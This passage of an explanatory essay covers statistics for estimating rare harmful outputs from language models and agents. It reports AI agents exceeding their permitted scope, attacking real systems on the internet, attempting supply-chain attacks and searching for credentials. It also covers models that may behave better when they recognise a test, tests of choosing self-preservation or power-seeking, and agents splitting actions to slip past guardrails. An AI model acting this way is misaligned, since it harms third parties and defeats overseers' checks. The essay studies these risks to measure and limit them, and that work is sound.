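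This makes the average over many users hard to interpret. If one person in 1,000 sends Phi-4 the first request in its worst wording and everyone else uses the original, the average probability of harm is 1.5 in a million. That is 300,000 times the figure for the original wording, and nearly all of it comes from that one person in 1,000. A tester who tried only the original wording would underestimate the average by that factor. The average would also change if a different wording became popular, perhaps because somebody posted it online, even if the model stayed the same.

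An analyst can reasonably use the average frequency of meteorites hitting nuclear reactors because nobody aims them. But an adversary who wants a harmful answer can try 25 wordings, keep the one that comes closest to working, and send it repeatedly. At the 28% that Llama-3.1-8B reaches for the second request, ten attempts give her a 96% chance of success. At 0.15% per attempt, a thousand attempts give her 78%. The relevant probability is therefore the highest among the wordings she can find. A company's average could be one in a billion over all its traffic, and she might still be almost certain to succeed. The company can reduce its exposure by limiting how often she tries, but this doesn't change the probability per attempt.

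### Could anyone prove an upper limit?

In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, the security researcher Thomas Dullien argues that safety for language models should mean being able to put a number and an upper limit on the probability that a model generates certain undesirable sequences of words. He prefers this to describing models as if they were people. If someone could add up the probabilities of all the undesirable sequences, they would know how often a model will produce one.

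Dullien thinks nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will produce an undesirable sequence. Calculating the probability of any single sequence is trivial, but adding up the probabilities of all the undesirable ones requires a rule that sorts every possible sequence into desirable and undesirable. People can mostly explain what they don't want only by giving examples. Developers therefore use examples and counterexamples to steer the model away from bad outputs, without being able to say exactly which outputs are bad.

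The sum would also be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 pieces. Importance sampling makes the sum manageable by estimating it from a sample, but a judge trained on examples still has to stand in for the missing definition, and judges make mistakes. The definition seems the harder problem. A list of household chemicals that people must never mix can protect one reader and show another how to cause harm, so no rule that looks only at the text could classify it correctly.

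In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) define harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations of a request up to a fixed length, and they calculate part of that total directly. Their program starts from the request and repeatedly adds the most probable next word pieces, building a tree of possible openings. A judge labels the end of every branch, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

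The program doesn't rescale the probabilities it keeps, so they add up to less than one, and the remainder belongs to discarded branches whose contents are unknown. If the judge is right, the harmful total in the tree is a lower limit on harmful reachability, and adding the remainder gives an upper limit. Kapoor and colleagues keep at most two word pieces at each of eight steps, so a tree has no more than 2⁸ = 256 endings. If two pieces always covered 99% of the probability, the tree would contain at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total, leaving up to 8% unknown. Where two pieces cover less, the remainder can be larger. An upper limit of several per cent can't show that the risk is below one in a million. The lower limit is more useful because it can be high enough to rule a model out.

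They ran this on 100 harmful requests and four small open models, none of which gave a harmful greedy answer to any request:

| Model | Reachability, plain request | Reachability, worst of 18 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 14.4% |

All four models would have scored perfectly on a test that took one greedy answer per request. Mistral-7B is by far the worst on plain requests, but the two Qwen models are worse under jailbreaks, so a company choosing between them would need to know who would use the product.

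An answer that agrees to help in its first eight word pieces may still turn out harmless. Kapoor and colleagues therefore sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak, and had a different judge score them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). These correlations are strong enough for deciding which requests to investigate first, but not for certifying that a request is safe.

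### Agents that can act

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to run programs or browse the web. It may take many steps to finish a task, and a harmful step can do damage before anyone reads about it. Testers usually report how often harmful steps occur per run, meaning one complete attempt at a task.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet against real people and organisations, which AISI had not set out to measure. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of actual harm.

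The overall rate was 8% (10 of 122 runs), but it differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would more likely than not get through nine runs without an incident. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

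The conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous uses. The public can't get the models in that form. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, although agents also broke the rules when the prompt was correct. The prompt listed several systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

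Anthropic's review of its own tests found intrusions in only about one run in 23,500. The two rates are hard to compare, because most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs presumably had no internet access and so could not have reached a real system. If Anthropic counted only runs with internet access, its rate would be higher, perhaps much higher.

AISI has since reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own.

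By OpenAI's own measurements, however, Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed internal coding tasks in a simulation and counted how often each model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 cases in 54,218 tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol, or about one in 740.

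Both results could be right. OpenAI's tasks came from everyday programming, where an agent seldom has anything to gain by attacking someone, while AISI tested what a model does when it has the opportunity to attack. A change in training could easily reduce misbehaviour in the first setting and increase it in the second. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer serious cases overall. A rate of one in 1,600 is low for a single task, but a service that ran a million similar tasks a day should expect about 630 serious cases daily.

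OpenAI acknowledges that "evaluation awareness" limits what its tests can establish, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in real use. The measured rate of harm would then be too low. In AISI's incident, the agents may have made the opposite mistake, taking the real internet for part of an exercise and being less careful as a result. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. That mistake would make the measured rate too high, and nobody knows how large either error is.

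Instructions can affect actions as strongly as wording affects answers. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, reports a simulated security exercise in which Astra exceeded the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers rewrote the rules to forbid this more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. If these second-hand figures are correct, a clearer prompt cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. An operator who ran Astra ten times under the original rules would have about a 72% chance of at least one breach, assuming the runs were independent. Two cases are too few to measure the new rate well, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 70. Clear rules are worth writing, but a company can't count on every customer to write them.

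### When a low rate is misleading

Some tests find no harmful actions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so these refusals are not evidence of what the models would do if they accepted.

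Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, offer a way to separate opportunity from choice. In their tests a model has a goal that it can protect only by doing something harmful. Each run ends in the harmful action, in a refusal, or in neither, for example because the model never finds the relevant information. The usual harmful-action rate is then a product:

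P(harmful action) = P(the model reaches a decision) × P(it chooses harm, given a decision)

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 20 end in harm, 20 in refusal and 960 in neither. The harmful-action rate is only 2%, but the model reached a decision in just 4% of the runs, and it chose harm in half of those. If a later version always reached a decision and still chose harm in half of its decisions, its rate would be 50%.

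Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B, as an agent in a simulated office. Its harmful-action rate was low mostly because it seldom reached a decision, and the rate fell further the more it had to discover for itself. If other models are similar, harmful actions could become much more common as agents get better at finishing their tasks, even if they are no more likely to choose harm when they reach a decision.

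## Can small tests forecast rare failures across billions of uses?

A tester who sees no failures at all still learns something about how often they happen. Suppose a model gives n independent answers and none of them is harmful. If each answer had probability p of being harmful, a clean run of this length would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). The largest p that gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies

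e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives n answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability, p, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean answers, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, because with any higher p the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that p is below the limit, which would also depend on how plausible each value of p was before the test. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and after a single failure the 95% limit is 4.7/n.

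To demonstrate the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour this way, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night, the test would still take about 340 years.

A company can test a language model much faster because it can run thousands of copies at once, but it may also need a much lower limit. The service with 2 billion requests a day needed a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the yearly chance of any harmful answer below 1%. Demonstrating that would take about 220 trillion answers with no harmful ones, or 300 years of the service's traffic. A service of any size would need to test 300 times as many answers as it will give, because for N requests p must be at most 0.01/N, and the test needs 3 ÷ (0.01/N) = 300N answers. At that scale, the judge's false alarms could also far outnumber any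 real failures.

A run of trials without failure is weak evidence that an equally long run in the future will also have no failures. If every value of p, the probability of failure per trial, from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before testing, then after n trials without failure the chance that the next m also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is about one half when m equals n. An engineer who has good reasons to expect a very small p can be more confident, but most of her confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

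### The limits of testing life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one such computer would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 running at once would take 114 years before one failed.

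Programmers usually fix each bug they find, so they might hope to forecast a program's reliability from its rate of improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's standard. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

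Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common bugs first, so the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and tests run before the repair are no evidence against that. Similarly, retraining a language model can introduce new faults, and tests run before the retraining are no evidence against them.

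Butler and Finelli also rejected having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. As with the three filters, the calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody knew how to demonstrate that complex software was ultra-reliable, and that engineers must account for this. They doubted that it was wise to add features to safety-critical systems just because software makes them easy to add. They also noted that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excludes software faults. Aviation regulators instead require manufacturers to follow a strict process for writing and checking critical software.

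Another way to work within the limit is to give software a job that needs only modest reliability. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has already gone wrong. Suppose a reactor needs the system once every ten years, and the software has handled 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure, which is a feasible number for engineers to run. The rule of three limits its failure probability to about one in 1,000 per emergency, so a failed shutdown should happen at most about once in 10,000 years.

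### Forecasting from near misses

Counting harmful answers wastes information. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and another with a one-in-a-trillion chance will probably both look safe after one answer each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the per-query harm probabilities instead. They want to forecast the highest of these probabilities among n requests in deployment, which they call the worst-query risk, from a much smaller number m of test requests. Their method has four steps:

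1. Collect m requests of the kind that users will send, and estimate the harm probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate how rare each one is. About one request in m scores as high as the top one, two in m as high as the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, plotted against the scores, and extend it to a share of one in n.

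The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.9 for one in a thousand and 0.4 for one half. It has no upper or lower limit, so every point on the extended line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

If Q is the score that one request in n reaches, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, then

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q)). The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer than low ones.

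Suppose, with invented figures, that the researchers test 1,000 requests. One in 100 has a harm probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For n = 100,000 it gives Q ≈ −1.41, or a probability of about 1.7%. (Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake. With these figures it would give 99.6%.)

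| Share of requests | Harm probability they reach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 45% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of harm from any single request by the same factor, here two thirds. Every test request had at most a small chance of producing harm, but the forecast is that a billion requests would include one that produces harm almost half the time.

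The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line at high scores. They chose this type by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so support for the assumption has to come from how well the forecasts work.

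### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. To save effort, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, which a program can calculate without generating any answers. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

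The forecast, made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores, was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were wrong by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large would hardly matter in practice, and the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than 0.02 on average.

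Looking for one fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their predictions of whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of a harmful answer were correct 75% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere when a multiple-choice question offered the option. They forecast the highest probability of that choice across different sets of standing instructions that a developer might give the model. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the error was 0.14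 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover only a tenfold range of rarity, from one in 100 to one in 1,000, so the line is sensitive to chance. If the line in the example had passed through 2 in 100,000 at the top measured point, instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 0.13%, a thirteenth of the original forecast. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but using 1,000 test requests to forecast one day of a service that answers 2 billion requests a day means extrapolating by a factor of two million. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for a similar forecast and found it reliable, but their deployment set was little more than twice the size of their test set, and both sets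 consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that one source of error is chance, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test requests as a one-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies from sample to sample, but averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-riskiest request is much closer to its assumed rarity. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply as the number of requests grows, and extending it overestimates the risk.

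The shape of the tail also affects the forecast. A straight-line forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster and faster as requests get rarer, and too high if the rise slows down.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of request. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low even if the test was a fair random sample.

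*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the version of this work for the ICML machine-learning conference, calls the forecast's usual bias towards over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". But Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

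This worrying result should carry more weight than the reassuring 34% in the earlier experiments. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the requests about a given substance from the same instruction, so those requests were probably more alike than the ones real people send.

No forecasting method can predict scores on rare requests if the common ones carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its scores easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

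They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast can do so by making the model worse. In one version without safeguards, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by blocking adjustments that would raise a risk score. It still needs examples of the rare attacks during training, so it offers little protection against kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

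### Using a less safe version of the model

The method of Jones and colleagues extrapolates from a few requests to many. Logit path extrapolation starts from a single request and estimates how often the model will give a harmful answer to it. It requires a less safe version of the same model, such as one altered so that it seldom refuses. For each possible next word piece, a program mixes the two versions' softmax scores, called logits:

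mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

It then samples an answer using the mixed scores. At α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. Harmful answers are common at values in between, so a tester can measure their rate at several of these values and extend the trend to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, a straight line through the logarithms of the rates gives about one in 3,200 at α = 1.

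In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate followed a roughly straight line once the rate was below about 50%. The test used requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and the task was to identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it also beat importance sampling. The method is therefore useful for choosing which requests to investigate. The result is weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are right, because a method can rank requests correctly even if every probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

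Like importance sampling with answer C, the method can miss failures that the less safe version doesn't share. Suppose the less safe version openly agrees to harmful requests, while the original model's rare failures are mostly short stories containing the requested information. Extrapolating the trend will then give the original model's rate of open agreement, which leaves out most of its failures.

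### Estimating how many inputs cause a bad output

For models that use greedy decoding, Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask for the total probability of all the inputs that lead to a bad output. If D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs, the quantity is

P(bad output) = Σ D(x), summed over every input x that produces a bad output

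Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random word pieces, for example from English text or computer code, and the "bad" output was a particular next word piece with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs. By the rule of three, that many runs without the bad output would show only that its probability was below about 5 in 100,000, which is true of every target.

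They compared two families of methods. One was importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the target, then correcting for how much the search favoured them. The simpler version chose the word piece at each position separately and worked better on the smaller models. Another changed one piece at a time, taking the whole input into account, and worked better on the larger models.

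The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the target. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output. The better of the two versions splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,000 records give over 4 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

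Importance sampling gave the best estimates, the recombination method came next, and a simple bell-curve method did barely better than guessing the same number every time. But importance sampling relies on a search, which can fail completely when the bad inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate, at about one in 2²⁵⁶, because the outputs behave like random numbers. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, explains in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that it is more interested in activation extrapolation for this reason, despite the worse results.

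Many of the methods produced estimates of exactly zero, for which the measure of error was undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a measure of error that works for zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

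Another method reaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten internal states passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, then nine levels give a probability of one in a billion, although no single stage is rare. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An engineer checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

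This is still far from forecasting harm in a real product. A company could block a single unwanted word piece, but harmful behaviour usually takes many pieces or several actions. People also don't write in random strings.

### When deployment differs from the test

To forecast failures in deployment, we also have to assume that the test cases resemble the ones users will send. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on how people use it. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

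The limit given by the rule of three is not guaranteed to hold if the mix of requests changes. Suppose a company has seen 3 billion harmless answers and concludes that the probability of harm is below one in a billion. Someone then publishes a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, and it soon appears in one request in a million. The average probability of harm is now at least one in 100 million, ten times the limit, although the model is the same.

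The line that Jones and colleagues fit is even more sensitive, because it depends on the highest few scores. They assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. In the password experiment, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the error, but this required samples of the deployment prompts. They also prove that two distributions of requests can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough.

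Logit path extrapolation doesn't use the frequency of requests, so it can still estimate the risk of a request after that request becomes more common. It can't predict which requests people will send, and applying it to 200 known requests gives no direct information about any others.

Wu and Hilton's estimates are for the distribution D, so they remain correct for D even when users behave differently. They can also give a limit for deployment if D is broad enough. If no input is more than 1,000 times as common in deployment as under D, a bad output is at most 1,000 times as likely. An attacker who repeatedly sends one bad input can make it trillions of times as common, which makes the limit useless. A broad D could still help to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, if D includes inputs that the model would treat as real use, but the estimate would have to be accurate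 at extremely low probabilities.

Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could keep measuring the highest harm probabilities in its live traffic and updating the forecast. That would help when people's requests change gradually, but much less when a jailbreak spreads suddenly.

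## What probability of a dangerous action should an AI system be allowed?

A company can check each action an AI agent proposes just before the agent takes it, instead of forecasting how often the agent will cause harm. A program called a guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold, C. Whoever installs the guardrail has to choose C.

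The guardrail also needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability that an action will cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability, because several theories may fit the data but disagree about what the action will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating an upper limit by taking the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging over all the theories.

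Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files, and three theories about the files fit the data (the figures are invented):

| Theory | Its probability, given the data | Chance that the deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| Someone uses them once a year | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The payroll system needs them | 1% | 20% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 0.2%, but the highest under any single theory is 20%. If the threshold C is 1%, a guardrail using the average would allow the deletion, and one using the highest would block it.

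To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail keeps the payroll theory if α is 0.5% but drops it if α is 5%. The highest chance of harm under the remaining theories is then 0.1%, which is below the average, so a guardrail with a large α can be less cautious than one that uses the average.

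### A limit on an unknown probability

The central result is an inequality:

P(harm | action, data, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, data, theory i)

The maximum covers every theory i that the guardrail keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every action the agent ever considers, as long as

α < δ × P(true theory)

Here P(true theory) is the probability that the guardrail gave the true theory before it saw any data.

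If the guardrail keeps the true theory, the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps is at least the true chance. So the limit can fail only if misleading data make the true theory look so improbable that the guardrail drops it. This is unlikely, because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. For example, a true theory that starts at 1% has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.01%.

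The proof needs strong assumptions. The guardrail's list of theories must include the true one and give it a starting probability above zero. The guardrail must also apply Bayes' rule exactly, which takes far too much calculation for any realistic list of theories. And a developer can only guess how small α has to be, because that depends on the true theory's starting probability, and nobody knows which theory is true.

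In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests that neural networks could approximate the calculation, and do so better with more computing power. That would help, because in most accounts of AI catastrophe more computing power increases the danger. But he also asks how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent that proposes many actions and takes whichever one passes will tend to take actions whose risk the guardrail has underestimated.

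Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent sought high payouts, but the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a certain level, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. The guardrail started with 1,024 equally probable theories about the payouts. To guarantee the limit with δ at 5%, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so explosions were rare and the agent won little, but it rejected very few when α was close to one, and explosions were frequent.

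For comparison, the researchers gave one guardrail the true theory. It prevented nearly all explosions when C was small, but not when C was 10%. A game can last 25 actions, and if each has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

### From one action to a million

A threshold of one in a billion per action sounds as strict as the aviation limit for the worst failures. But if an agent takes a million actions just below the threshold, the total chance of harm can be as high as

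1,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. A company with 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would reach a million actions in less than two and a half hours. Over a year, it could expect up to three or four harmful actions.

The guarantee can also fail with a probability of up to δ, so the chance of any harm over n actions is at most δ + nC. Once nC is well below δ, lowering C further barely reduces this bound. Suppose the company wants δ to be one in 1,000, and the true theory started with a probability of one in a million. Then α has to be below one in a billion, and the guardrail has to keep every theory whose probability is at least a billionth. If C is also one in a billion, such a theory can block an action even if it adds only about 10⁻¹⁸ to the average chance of harm. Theories that hardly anyone believes might therefore prevent an agent with this guardrail from doing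 anything.

A budget for a whole plan limits the total directly. If uₜ is the upper limit on the chance of harm from action t, the guardrail allows the plan to continue only while

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ ≤ B

where B is the largest total chance of harm that the company will accept. Suppose B is one in a million. An agent that is reorganising a database makes 999 small edits, each with a chance of harm of one in ten billion, and one deletion with a chance of one in two million. The total is about 0.6 in a million, so the budget allows the plan. A limit of one in a billion per action would block the deletion, but would allow another agent to take 100,000 actions just below the limit, with a total risk 100 times the budget.

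A per-action limit also gives an agent a reason to split an action into parts. If one large bank transfer has a five-in-a-billion chance of harm, the guardrail blocks it, but ten smaller transfers, each with a tenth of the risk, would all pass. Under a budget, splitting the transfer makes no difference because the total risk is the same.

The company needs one budget for all its agents over, say, a year. If every new plan came with its own budget, an agent could start as many plans as it liked, and the risks would add up as they did for the town councils. The company may also want a limit per action, so that no single step can use up most of the year's budget.

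The company must also decide what happens when the guardrail blocks every action. In the gambling simulation the game ended, but a self-driving car can't just stop in the middle of a motorway. If the car speeds up gradually towards a sharp bend, no single increase in speed is likely to cause a crash within the next second. By the time the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, it may be too late to brake.

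Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that addresses this. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious one is ready to take over. Before each step, a program checks that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after that step. The program only has to look a couple of steps ahead. For the car, it would have to forbid any speed at which the simpler controller could no longer brake in time for the bend.

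### Lower limits for worse harms

The guardrail treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so a single threshold would allow the same probability for losing a document as for killing a patient. A company could instead define several levels of harm and set a separate limit for each. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) mentions a tool for setting these limits, called a societal risk curve, which shows how many times a year society will accept a harmful event of each size.

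The simplest curve keeps the expected harm constant. If society accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills one person, it would accept a one in 10 million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000. For one that kills all 8 billion people, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, which is higher than Kent's limit for the colliders.

Allowing the same expected harm for accidents of every size is probably too lenient for the largest ones. A company can compensate customers for many small losses and learn from each one, which is impossible after an accident that kills everyone. Aviation's limits on the probability of a failure also fall steeply as the failure gets worse.

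### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio's guardrail belongs to a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio among them, call guaranteed safe AI. They want AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and they doubt that testing alone can show this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety training within a day. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

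- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and can include limits on their probability.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

In Bengio's guardrail, the world model is the list of theories, the specification is the definition of harm together with C, and the verifier is the program that compares the highest chance of harm with C. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally decide through collective deliberation which risks the specification permits.

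Critics object that a proof about a world model guarantees nothing about the world. Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, quotes a critic on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that part of its landing software was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was faulty.

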